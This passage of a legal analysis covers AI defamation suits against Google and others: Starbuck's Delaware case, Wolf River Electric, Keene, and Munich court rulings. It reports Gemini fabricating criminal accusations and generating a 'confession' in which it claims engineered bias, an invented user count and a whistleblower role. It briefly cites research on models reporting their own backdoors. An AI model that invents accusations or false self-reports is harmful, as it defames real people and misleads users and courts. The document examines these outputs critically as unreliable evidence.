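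No court ruled on these claims. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025 and said in a joint statement, quoted by KION, that they had "resolved this matter to our mutual satisfaction". Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. He had asked for $5 million, and Attitude reports that Meta did not disclose whether it paid him anything.

Starbuck's complaint against Meta made a stronger case for publication than his complaint against Google did. It included screenshots from people other than Starbuck and named one of those people.

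### What Delaware asks at this stage

A motion to dismiss comes before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Delaware judges accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and let the case continue if recovery is "reasonably conceivable". Adams said this means success need only be possible, not probable. Federal courts are stricter and require the claim to be plausible.

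Google argued that defamation plaintiffs must meet a higher standard because long lawsuits can discourage speech. Adams traced the cases Google cited back to federal decisions and found no Delaware authority for a higher standard. The summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer recorded six days after the ruling, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive". Starbuck could sue there because Google, like many large American companies, is organised under Delaware law.

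### Publication and the figure of 2,843,917

Google first argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the 22 statements. The company told the court that the suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled", according to Brittain's (2025) Reuters report, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

Starbuck answered that the statements had reached several groups of people, including his children and colleagues. He alleged that a woman had asked him about assault accusations after a member of her mothers' group looked him up with Google's AI, and that a stranger believed, also from Google's AI, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He also alleged that Gemini had generated a claim that it had given false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users".

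Adams relied heavily on that number. If it was right, a great many people had received something false about Starbuck. Somebody must also have received each of the 22 statements. She had to draw inferences in his favour, so she inferred that the recipients of those statements included some of those people, not just Starbuck himself. She called the figure "the necessary link" between the statements and their readers.

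Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the model of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe its user count. Adams replied that Google was asking her to infer that the AI's output was never true. That overstates Google's argument, which required only that this number had no credible source. A model can be right about many things and still make up a statistic. But Adams had no evidence about what Gemini could look up, and she thought it at least possible that the product tracked its users and had counted them correctly.

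The two people who approached Starbuck are better evidence, because they learned of the accusations through ordinary use of the product. But he did not give their names or exact dates, and the conversations may have happened before his lawyers wrote to Google. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that she would eventually need to identify these people and take their testimony. Adams agreed that this might be difficult but left it for later.

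### Why Walters did not decide the case

Google relied on the finding in *Walters v. OpenAI* that no reasonable reader would have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had reached that conclusion after discovery. The Delaware case had no discovery record. Requiring Starbuck to describe exactly how each reader came across each statement would force him to finish discovery before it began.

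Delaware law also differs from Georgia law, under which it helped OpenAI that the only recipient did not believe the accusation. A Delaware plaintiff need only prove that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, whether or not any actual reader did.

Google also relied on its warnings to users. Starbuck had not mentioned them in his complaint, so Google asked the court to take judicial notice of their wording. Adams declined because she could not tell which warning had appeared on which screen, or how prominently. The warnings may still help Google at summary judgment or at trial.

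Walters blamed OpenAI for releasing a fallible product, whereas Starbuck claims that Google intended the falsehoods and ignored his letters about them. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. It is hard to see why a disclaimer should help much, since warning that a product makes mistakes would hardly excuse a company for rigging it to defame someone.

### Bringing knowledge home to people at Google

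For this motion, the parties agreed that Starbuck is a public figure, so actual malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Courts made this rule with newspapers in mind, where a reporter and an editor usually handle each article. Nobody at Google handled these answers individually, and Adams found little case law on who the responsible people would be.

Adams accepted three kinds of allegation as support. The first was the model's output describing a "deliberate, engineered bias", which she called "sensational" but would not disregard before discovery. The second was Starbuck's earlier posts on X. These concerned Bard, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini, and the two might share a design. The third was the letters of July and August 2025. She added that the models' invented sources could also count.

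Neither side had shown Adams the letters. Google argued that Starbuck should have pleaded their contents and that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams answered that Google could have produced them too. She thought it possible that the letters identified the same 22 claims and reached people who police the models' output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She was also not convinced that the legal department falls outside the people responsible, because running such a product takes a team.

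The dates are a problem for her scenario, because the letters came before all 22 statements. The letters could have identified those claims only if Google's models had already been making them. That is easy to imagine for the Capitol riot, which came up four times, but less so for the shooting in October. A model with a trained-in bias against someone may invent a different crime each time, with new victims and witnesses, so a letter listing earlier accusations would not match later ones.

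Starbuck's lawyers could get around this by giving notice of the tendency as well as the examples. Suppose they send a letter stating that he has never been arrested, charged or accused of assault, and attach a clean records search. Anyone who read it would have reason to doubt any later answer that gave him a criminal record, even for a crime no model had attributed to him before. The case may have to settle whether this amounts to knowing that a particular statement is false, or at least to recklessness about it. Volokh's filter for known falsehoods would not be enough here, but a rule against unsourced criminal allegations about Starbuck might be.

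Starbuck alleges that Google did nothing to fix the problem. If Google did try and failed, but its engineers believed in good faith that the correction had worked, it would also have a decent answer to the charge of actual malice.

### Damages, and what has happened since

The disagreement over which state's law applied mattered most for damages. Delaware presumes harm from certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not, and Google argued that he had failed to plead any real injury. Adams cited a Tennessee Supreme Court decision under which emotional distress is enough. Starbuck describes a fear that someone who believes the stories will attack his family, made worse by earlier death threats and by the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Adams held that this was sufficient under either state's law and did not choose between them.

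The ruling cleared the way for discovery. Public developments since then have mostly been commentary, such as the Hoover discussion and an article by Clay Calvert (2026) in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, published in September by the American Enterprise Institute. The part of the case that has attracted the most attention is the one described in Calvert's subtitle, "When a Chatbot Allegedly Rats Out Its Maker".

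### The chatbot's confession

On September 9, 2025, in reply to a prompt that the complaint does not reproduce, Gemini generated an answer about its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" on Starbuck. The answer attributed this tendency to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. It also included the user count and a claim that the model had tried to flag the issue with Google and that Google had not acted. In a later answer, Gemini generated claims that Google wanted to silence a critic and that Gemini was a whistleblower hoping to expose the company.

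Google told the court that manipulative prompts probably produced the statements about Starbuck. Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025), which is hostile to Google, quotes the company asking in its motion who was at the keyboard and whether that person was genuinely looking for information or testing the system. Google also argued that Starbuck had "himself elicited at least some" of the statements. The complaint gives this some support, because by Starbuck's own account one of the questions was how many victims he had, which presupposes that there were some. But a sound assistant would answer "none that I know of", and many real users ask leading questions too.

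Volokh thinks other parts of the suit could succeed, but he calls the AI's supposed admissions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). In his view, what a defendant's AI generates about the facts or the law is not an admission, and it is not evidence of what the facts or the law are. The transcript proves what the product outputs to users, but not whether the output is true, which depends on what information the model could have had.

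Volokh's position may be slightly too strong, because a model's description of its own habits can carry some information about them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour in words. The models often described it correctly when asked about themselves afterwards. Some could also report that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off, though by default they could not state the trigger.

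That information is unreliable, though. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) artificially activated the internal pattern for a concept inside several Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the answers in this case come from a Gemini model from September 2025.

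Gemini's remark that it tends to fabricate stories about Starbuck is therefore the most credible part of the confession. The remark might reflect something in the model's parameters, but it might equally reflect the conversation, because a user who has just pointed out several falsehoods has given the model enough material to generate it.

The claim about Google's motive is different because training changes a model's parameters without recording why an engineer chose the examples. Betley and colleagues' models could describe a taste for risk, but that result doesn't suggest that a model can distinguish behaviour its developer wanted from behaviour that arose by accident. Information about a motive could have reached Gemini only through training text or search results that discussed one. The most likely text of that kind was public speculation, perhaps including Starbuck's own posts accusing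 Google of bias, in which case his evidence would partly repeat his allegation.

The user count is even weaker evidence. A model's parameters do not update as people use it, and one conversation normally has no access to the others. To arrive at 2,843,917, Gemini would have needed a tool for searching Google's logs and a way to judge which of millions of answers about Starbuck were false. Starbuck describes no such tool. He also presents the number as current on the day he sued, though Gemini seems to have produced it six weeks earlier, before four of the 22 statements existed. The claim about flagging the problem to Google fails for similar reasons, unless the product had a way to do so.

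According to Starbuck's complaint, Bard generated a false statement in 2023 that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him. This is awkward for Starbuck because he also asks the court to trust a later chatbot's output about Google's internal conduct.

Starbuck may not need the confession to prove actual malice, which does not require spite, if he can show that Google ignored his letters. The confession mattered more for proving publication, because its user count stood in for evidence from real readers. He will now need that evidence.

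### A better test for bias

Starbuck's comparison between himself and Ocasio-Cortez was a reasonable kind of test, but one answer about each person proves very little. A model's output varies between conversations, and even a small change in the wording of a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer.

Suppose instead that an expert runs a larger version of the Pellworth test, again with fresh conversations and web search off. Using a single version of the model, the expert asks a neutral question, such as "Who is this person, and what are they known for?", 200 times about the plaintiff and 200 times about each of 50 activists of similar fame. Reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test check every criminal allegation in the answers against court records and news archives.

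In the invented results, false criminal allegations appear in 60 of the 200 answers about the plaintiff (30%) and 200 of the 10,000 other answers (2%). If the plaintiff's true rate were also 2%, the expert would expect about four false answers. Random variation might produce eight or nine, but essentially never 60. The test therefore shows a stable tendency to accuse this person falsely, which is trained-in bias as long as no standing instruction or other added text explains it. It also refutes the objection about leading questions.

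The average of 2% could be misleading, however. Each of the 50 people may have about four false answers, or three of them may have about 60 each and the rest almost none. In the second case, the plaintiff is one of several unlucky people. The expert should publish the rate for every person.

The tiny probability of getting 60 by chance is also not the probability that nobody singled the plaintiff out. A plaintiff who was no different from the other 50 would still have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of having the highest rate. Even this figure makes the claim look stronger than it is, because among many thousands of public figures, a few will have very high rates by accident, and they are the ones likely to sue once they discover the answers.

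None of this shows intent, because skewed data or an unforeseen effect of fine-tuning could produce the same 30%. Complaints can even make the problem worse, because a posted screenshot of a false accusation adds another web page that links the name to the crime, and a later model may train on it.

Comparisons with other companies' models give mixed evidence on whether Google engineered the bias. Starbuck alleges that other companies' assistants refused to repeat Google's accusations, which suggests that the accusations are not widespread on the web. But both Meta's model and Google's placed him at the Capitol on January 6, and Google's executives did not take part in training Meta's model. The shared error seems more likely to have come from similar training text, or from both models generating what was plausible for a conservative activist that day, than from a plan at one company.

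The expert can also test the theory of political engineering more directly. Gemini's answer said Starbuck was "not the only one", so other conservatives who criticise Google should have high rates too. Suppose the 50 comparison subjects include 25 conservatives, with an average rate of 3%, and 25 liberals, with an average of 1%. That difference might reflect a mild political slant, but it would be far too small to explain a rate of 30%. If the conservative critics averaged 25%, the theory would deserve much more attention, though skewed data could still be the cause.

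Comparing versions of the model would help locate the source of the bias. If the rate was already 28% after pretraining, the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples probably did not create the problem. If it rose from 3% to 30% during fine-tuning, Starbuck's expert should examine those examples and the instructions to human raters. Google publicly releases the parameters of its Gemma models, so the expert could do much of this testing without Google's cooperation, provided the expert can identify the right version. For Gemini, Google would have to give access.

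### What Google's records could show

Proof of intent or knowledge has to come from people and documents. Starbuck's lawyers can ask for several kinds of records, if Google has kept them.

| Record | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| Logs of conversations that mention Starbuck | Who received which statement, what they had asked, and whether the account belonged to Starbuck or his lawyers |
| Records of the warnings on screen | What an ordinary reader had seen before reading the answer |
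| Emails and support tickets about the posts on X and the two letters | Who knew of the accusations, when they knew, and what they decided |
| Sonnenberg's messages to the engineers | Whether people working on Bard learned of the problem in 2023 |
| Fine-tuning examples, instructions to raters and standing instructions | Whether anyone told the model to treat Starbuck or his allies differently |
| Training text that contains his name | Whether lopsided or mistaken sources explain the accusations |
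| Saved versions of the models, with test results | When the tendency appeared and whether Google had measured it |
| Lists of blocked names and claims | Whether Google could have stopped the statements and had done so for others |
| Internal messages about Starbuck | Motive, or the lack of one |

An instruction to disparage Starbuck would prove most of his case by itself. Without one, his most likely way to prove actual malice is with emails showing that a lawyer forwarded the August letter to someone who runs Gemini, and that this person understood it and decided not to change the model. Internal test results could also help. If Google had measured a false-accusation rate of 30% for Starbuck and done nothing, it could hardly maintain that nobody there doubted the answers.

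The logs would also give a real number to replace Gemini's. If 10,000 people had asked a neutral question about Starbuck and 30% of the answers contained a false criminal allegation, about 3,000 people would have read one. But if the logs showed that all 22 statements went only to Starbuck and people testing the system for him, Google would have the evidence Adams required for its argument about publication. Google can also demand the full conversation of September 9, including whatever the user typed before Gemini generated its confession.

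## Wolf River Electric and Keene v. Google: lost contracts and ignored complaints

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, can point to customers who cancelled their contracts after reading a false statement from Google's AI. Starbuck still has to find evidence of this kind. Wolf River's dispute closely resembles the invented story of Pellworth Windows, since both involve a regional contractor, homeowners checking its reputation and an accusation that it cheats them. James Keene, who is suing Google in a federal court in Chicago, has less proof of loss than Wolf River but a better record of complaints.

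### A lawsuit that the attorney general never filed

In early September 2024, Wolf River's employees found an AI Overview about their company. According to this summary, the Minnesota attorney general was suing Wolf River for misleading customers about savings, pressuring them, and tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees. Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) quotes six such summaries, which are inconsistent. One dates the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third lists Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although the company makes no loans, and adds that the attorney general had recovered more than $300,000 for consumers.

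These stories are based on two real lawsuits, but Wolf River was not a defendant in either. The attorney general sued a group of solar sales companies and lenders in April 2022, and in March 2024 he sued four lenders over $35 million in hidden fees.

Google's first summary cited four web pages: a Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales, a customer review on Angie's List, the attorney general's announcement of the 2022 lawsuit, and a local news report about that lawsuit. Wolf River alleges that none of them mentions a lawsuit against it, and that the announcement and the news report don't mention the company at all. It makes no such claim about the Star Tribune article. If that article criticised Wolf River, Google can argue that accurate reporting put off some of the customers.

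Many of the searches included the word "lawsuit", but Google itself offered that wording. When people typed the company's name, the search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Google explains that these suggestions reflect real searches by other people, so they may have begun with somebody's honest question. A homeowner who clicked on one was using the product as Google designed it, which makes these searches different from the leading questions that Google complained about in Starbuck's case.

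The warning was also much less visible than the one in *Walters*. Users had to click "Show more" on one summary to see, at the bottom, "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." This would be of very little help to a homeowner trying to judge whether the attorney general is suing an installer.

### Lost contracts and the price of a reputation

Walters claimed no loss at all. Wolf River lists four customers who walked away within nine days in March 2025.

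| Date | What the customer did | Price of the work |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Cancelled, referring to lawsuits that came up when he "Googled" the company | $39,680 |
| March 4 | Turned down a proposal after reading online that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 |
| March 5 | Cancelled over the statements on Google, though the chief executive said they were false | $150,000 |
| March 11 | A non-profit dropped a solar project and a lighting project, citing "several lawsuits in the last year" | $174,044 |

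These customers could testify about what they read and why they left, which would prove both publication and harm. But the evidence is uneven. The non-profit mentioned lawsuits, but the complaint does not show that it mentioned Google. Another customer sent the company a screenshot of an AI Overview, which is strong proof of publication, but Wolf River does not allege that this person cancelled anything.

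The four losses add up to about $390,000. The complaint asks for more than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts, but a letter served with it put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. By June 2025, Wolf River's estimate had risen to between $110 million and $210 million. The four named contracts amount to less than 2% of even the $24.7 million figure, and they date from 2025. Wolf River may well have lost other contracts, since PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancellations late in 2024. The contract price also overstates the damage, because a company that loses a job saves the cost of the panels and labour. If Wolf River kept 20% of the price as profit, its loss on these four customers would be about $78,000.

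To recover tens of millions of dollars, Wolf River will need an expert to estimate how many customers left without giving a reason. Suppose it signed 200 contracts per quarter before the AI Overviews appeared and 120 afterwards. If similar installers' sales fell by 25% in the same period, Wolf River would have expected 150 contracts, so only 30 of the 80 missing contracts could be blamed on Google. Some of those 30 customers may instead have read the Star Tribune article or found a cheaper installer.

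Wolf River's letter also claimed presumed damages, for which it would probably have to prove actual malice, as Pellworth would. For ordinary damages, negligence is probably enough. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, says Wolf River's case is "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of economic loss. Volokh notes that four Wolf River officers have joined the suit because some AI Overviews named them too. They would have to prove harm to their own reputations, since the cancelled contracts belonged to the company.

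### Back to a Minnesota court

Wolf River sued Google in Ramsey County state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court on June 9. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, large corporate defendants often prefer federal court, partly because they worry about local bias and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but it has only 30 days from the first document that shows the case qualifies. Wolf River's complaint sought "in excess of $50,000," which left unclear whether the case met that threshold. Google argued that it had moved the case in time, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan held on January 9, 2026 that the 30 days began on March 14 with the $24.7 million letter. Google had taken 87 days, so he sent the case back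 to Minnesota's courts. No court had ruled on the substance of Wolf River's claims by then, and none appears to have done so since.

### When the error lies in the summary

These stories about Wolf River probably came from mixed-up search results rather than a trained-in bias. A search for the company's name and "lawsuit" would bring up pages about Wolf River alongside pages about Minnesota's solar lawsuits, and a model combining them into one answer could easily link the company to the wrong case. The dates support this explanation, because the attorney general sued other firms in 2022 and March 2024. Wolf River also alleges that the accusation appeared only on Google. Still, outsiders can't rule out that something in the model's parameters made the mistake more likely.

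The false stories lasted at least six months, but an error that arises while generating an answer can recur for as long as the same search retrieves the same pages. Persistence is therefore weaker evidence of trained-in bias in an AI Overview than it would be in a chatbot with web search off.

To prove negligence, a plaintiff with a complaint about training has to show which of billions of documents a careful developer would have removed or balanced, while Wolf River can ask why Google displayed an accusation without checking it against the four pages it cited. Even a simple search for the company's name would have shown that two of those pages never mentioned it. A better check would have a second model read each page and judge whether it supports the accusation. That model would make mistakes, but its task is much narrower than monitoring the accuracy of all output, which OpenAI's expert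 in *Walters* testified that the company could not feasibly do. Wolf River still needs evidence that such a check was practical in 2024 and would have caught this error.

The likely defendant can also change. Google trains the model and runs the search engine, so it is responsible for both. If a deployer had built the search and summary system on another company's model, Wolf River would have reason to sue the deployer first. A dataset host would have little connection to the claim. The remedy is also quicker, because Google can stop showing a summary for a particular search without retraining the model.

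This kind of error can enter training data later. On February 27, 2025, a Reddit user wrote that Wolf River was "also being sued by the MN attorney general". Wolf River believes that the user got this from Google and that competitors were also spreading the claim. One AI Overview had also suggested that dissatisfied customers complain to the attorney general, and several did. A future model trained on such posts could repeat the accusation without searching the web, and its source would then be something a person wrote.

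### Keene's life sentence

In 1997, James Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed to help the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. Hall was convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene told the story in a memoir that became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that between May 24 and June 27, 2025, people who searched for his net worth, or asked whether he was still alive, got false AI Overviews about him. He alleges that one described him as serving life without parole for the murders of three women, and that another placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence at Butner, and the system seems to have attributed that sentence to Keene, the informant, much as Bing mixed up Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Battle.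 Each AI Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claim.

Keene sued, and Google asked Judge Thomas Durkin to dismiss the case. In January 2026, the company argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). Durkin rejected that argument on September 14, in an opinion that Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length. Google said that AI Overviews always carry a notice that they "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyers found no notice in test searches. Durkin left that dispute for later and analysed the statements as if no warning existed.

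Google also argued that users could easily have checked the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because a factual sentence with a citation looks like a summary of something readers could verify, which gives them less reason to check. This is a sensible view of how people use search engines, and it would help Wolf River too.

Durkin then distinguished *Walters*, in which Riehl had deliberately asked a language model to summarise a document and had several reasons to doubt the result. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact and may not have asked for an AI answer. But this distinction does not protect every chatbot, because a person who asks ChatGPT whether Keene is alive also wants a fact, and may have seen no warning except the standing notice under the text box.

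The ruling let Keene's case continue over three of the four statements, without deciding whether Google had defamed him. It rejected his claim over the fourth, that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", presumably because the statement was too close to his actual guilty plea.

### What Google knew, and when

By his own account, Keene sent Google two complaints in the last week of May 2025, on the 27th and the 31st, and a third after the AI Overview of June 27. He alleges that Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. Starbuck's lawyers also sent letters, but no judge has yet seen what was in them. An apology is better evidence, because it suggests that someone at Google read the complaint and accepted that the statement was false. (An automatic reply would prove much less.)

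Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report on the filing, describes him as a limited-purpose public figure who must prove actual malice. He argues that Google showed actual malice by failing to correct the falsehoods over seventeen months. A court will probably assess each statement separately, because it has to ask what Google knew when it published that statement.

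| Date of AI Overview | Alleged claim | What Google had received by then |
|---|---|---|
| May 24–30, 2025 | Life sentence; murders of three women | No complaint before May 27, then one |
| June 27, 2025 | Life sentence in Butner | Two complaints |
| June 15, 2026 | Life sentence in Butner | Three complaints and the lawsuit |
| July 8, 2026 | "successful drug/gun dealer" | The same |
| September 27, 2026 | "former drug-dealing kingpin" | The same, plus Durkin's ruling |
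| September 28, 2026 | Ten years for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy" | The same, plus Durkin's ruling |

The first AI Overviews are the hardest to connect to anything people at Google knew. The statement of June 15, 2026 is far more useful to Keene. If his account is right, the claim about a life sentence in Butner reappeared while Google's lawyers were in court over it, so Google could hardly say that nobody there knew. Keene would still have to show that the people responsible for AI Overviews knew, and that they did not honestly believe they had fixed the problem.

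The later statements are weaker. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. But his earlier complaints concerned a life sentence, and a complaint that he is not a murderer does not notify Google that he never sold guns. "Kingpin" may also be an exaggeration of something true, since he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy.

For Wolf River, notice would instead make it easier to prove that Google was careless. Its complaint describes no warning to Google before the lawsuit, so it has little support for its allegation that Google acted knowingly during that period. As a private company, it can still argue that Google was careless before anyone complained. Google then learned exactly what was false from the complaint and letter of March 2025. If the same accusation appeared afterwards, Wolf River would no longer need to show that Google should have anticipated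 the error. It could argue that Google failed to do what a reasonable company would do about a false accusation it already knew of. Repeated failure to act might even support actual malice and presumed damages.

Notice also matters for Keene's damages, because he wants them without proving a particular loss, and as a public figure he can get such damages only by proving actual malice. He has listed no cancelled deals like Wolf River's. He has named people who saw the same or similar answers, but the first AI Overviews reached family, friends and acquaintances, many of whom must have known he was not in prison. The amount he wants is unclear from his filing, which mentions $2.5 million on the first page and what seems to be $250 million later.

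### The same accusation in other words

Google can easily correct a single answer, but because an AI Overview is not a stored article, a slightly different search may produce a new version of the same accusation. Suppressing the summary for "Jimmy Keene net worth" does not change the answer for people who ask whether he is still alive. Blocking the words "life sentence" would not stop an answer saying he "will never leave prison".

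A broader filter would catch more of these but would also remove true statements. Any good summary of *Black Bird* names Keene and also mentions a suspected serial killer and a long prison sentence. The filter would have to identify which man each statement describes, which the original system seems to have failed to do.

Google could also take the cruder step of not showing AI Overviews for searches about Keene. Users would lose a convenient paragraph but keep the ordinary search results, including the Wikipedia page. Blocking a name in a chatbot takes away much more, since the user may get no answer. Because Google has this option, it is harder for the company to argue that it could do nothing about a known falsehood. A Munich court reasoned similarly about AI Overviews, finding that only Google could reliably stop similar claims from returning, according to Malwarebytes' *Google can be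 liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026).

Whether a failed correction amounts to fault should depend on how Google tested it. Suppose engineers ask 40 questions about Keene, 25 times each, and find a false criminal claim in 300 of the 1,000 answers. After the correction, they repeat the test and find 3. If people then make 100,000 similar searches, about 300 will still return a false criminal claim. It would be hard to call those engineers reckless, because they measured the problem and removed 99% of it. A private plaintiff might still persuade a jury that leaving the summaries on was negligent, because Google could easily have turned them off. An engineer who changed one answer and never tried a second question would have a much weaker defence against a claim of either recklessness or negligence.

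### Other suits, and no damages so far

The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Canada over an AI Overview that falsely described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert of his in December 2025 after seeing the claim, so he, like Wolf River, can identify a customer he lost. He should find it easier to meet the fault requirements than either American plaintiff, because Canadian common law does not require a defamation plaintiff to prove even carelessness, as the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Grant v. Torstar Corp.* (2009). A defendant can still rely on defences such as truth.

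In the United States, an early count by PPC Land found at least six AI defamation suits over two years, and The Volokh Conspiracy's count had reached nine by June 2026. No court appears to have awarded damages in any of these suits. Wolf River's $24.7 million and Keene's possible $250 million are only demands.

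## The Munich and Hamburg rulings: AI answers as the company's own statements

German courts have ordered Google and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to stop repeating false AI-generated statements. The courts did not ask whether anyone at either company was careless, so the plaintiffs avoided the argument over fault that Walters lost and that Starbuck and Keene still face. The orders came within months but did not award any money.

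### Stopping a statement and paying for it

Section 823 of the German Civil Code requires people to pay compensation if they intentionally or negligently violate certain rights of others. Courts protect reputation as part of one of these rights, the general right of personality, and extend a version of that right to companies and associations. Section 1004 lets property owners demand that someone stop interfering with their property, and courts apply it by analogy to reputation.

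German lawyers use the word *Störer*, roughly "disturber", for the person who has to stop a violation. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, defines a *Störer* as anyone who causes a violation or willingly contributes to it, regardless of fault. The plaintiff must show that the violation was unlawful and could happen again. Courts usually infer the risk of repetition from the first violation. To remove that risk, the defendant normally has to sign an undertaking to stop, with a contractual penalty for breaking it.

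If Pellworth Windows were a Munich firm, it could seek an injunction against the fraud story without knowing why the model generated it. The cause would matter if Pellworth also wanted compensation for its cancelled $14,000 order. It would then have to prove its loss and show that the AI company was at least negligent. That raises most of the questions the Georgia court faced in *Walters*.

### The publishers and someone else's scam

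The Munich plaintiffs were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026), someone searched on January 20, 2026 for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam". Google's search box suggested the damaging word, as it had suggested "lawsuit" for Wolf River.

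The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second version six days later also listed invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

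Google's system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. Both versions cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers. The error seems to have occurred when the system generated the answer, rather than coming from a trained-in bias, though the judges did not need to decide this.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A similar AI Overview appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google attributed this revision to machine learning and argued that it had removed any risk of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had signed no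 undertaking and nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again.

### Why the text was Google's own

Google relied on a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Under that decision, a search engine has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance, because it cannot check every page it lists, has no contact with the authors, and makes the internet usable. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews because they too display other people's information.

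The Munich judges rejected this mainly because the AI Overview contained statements that did not appear in any of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers to the other companies. The judges also pointed out that the system had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and order, with an opening "Yes" and a list of advice. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

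The reasons for leniency were also weaker here. Google can check an AI Overview against the pages it draws on without contacting their authors. Users can also find what they need from ordinary links, so the internet would still work without AI Overviews. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

Google also relied unsuccessfully on a 2013 decision about search suggestions, under which a search engine generally has to act only once it knows of a violation. The judges reasoned that a suggestion adds a word to the user's question, whereas an AI Overview answers it.

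The judges also considered who else the publishers could have sued. The owners of the linked websites had never accused the publishers of anything, so an order against those owners would have achieved nothing. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to stop a false statement that takes some research to disprove. This argument applies equally to trained-in bias, where there may be no web page behind the accusation.

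The judgment leaves some doubt about whether Google is liable before it receives a complaint. The judges called Google directly responsible, but added that a duty to check might arise only after notice. They did not have to decide, since the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources.

### The Digital Services Act and the links

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information for its users is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided that it acts promptly once it finds out. The court held that Google could not use this protection because it had produced the AI Overview itself. The same protection could matter to organisations that store training data.

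The DSA would not have prevented this order even if Google had counted as a host, since Article 6(4) lets national courts order hosts to end a violation, as the judges noted. The finding that the text was Google's own therefore mattered more for overcoming the German case law on search engines. It would matter under the DSA if the publishers later sought damages, because a host without knowledge of the content could otherwise rely on the exemption. American courts face a similar question about whose content an AI answer is when a company invokes Section 230.

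Google also argued that informed users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the AI Overview to a newspaper's front page. German law has long accepted that some people read only the headline, and a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview also makes sense by itself, and nothing in this one suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be little use if users had to check every link behind it.

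This agrees with Judge Durkin's view in Keene's case that a citation makes an answer look more trustworthy. But the Munich judges had no prominent warning to consider, so they did not have to decide whether putting "this may be wrong" above the text would have been enough to protect Google. Their general principle, that a speaker usually remains responsible for a statement that readers could disprove, suggests it would not have been.

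### Customer reviews and machine opinions

Besides the mix-up between companies, the case involved real customer complaints. Google produced reviews about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, and argued that they supported several of the statements, such as the claims that the publishers did not unlock digital content that customers had paid for and could not be reached by phone.

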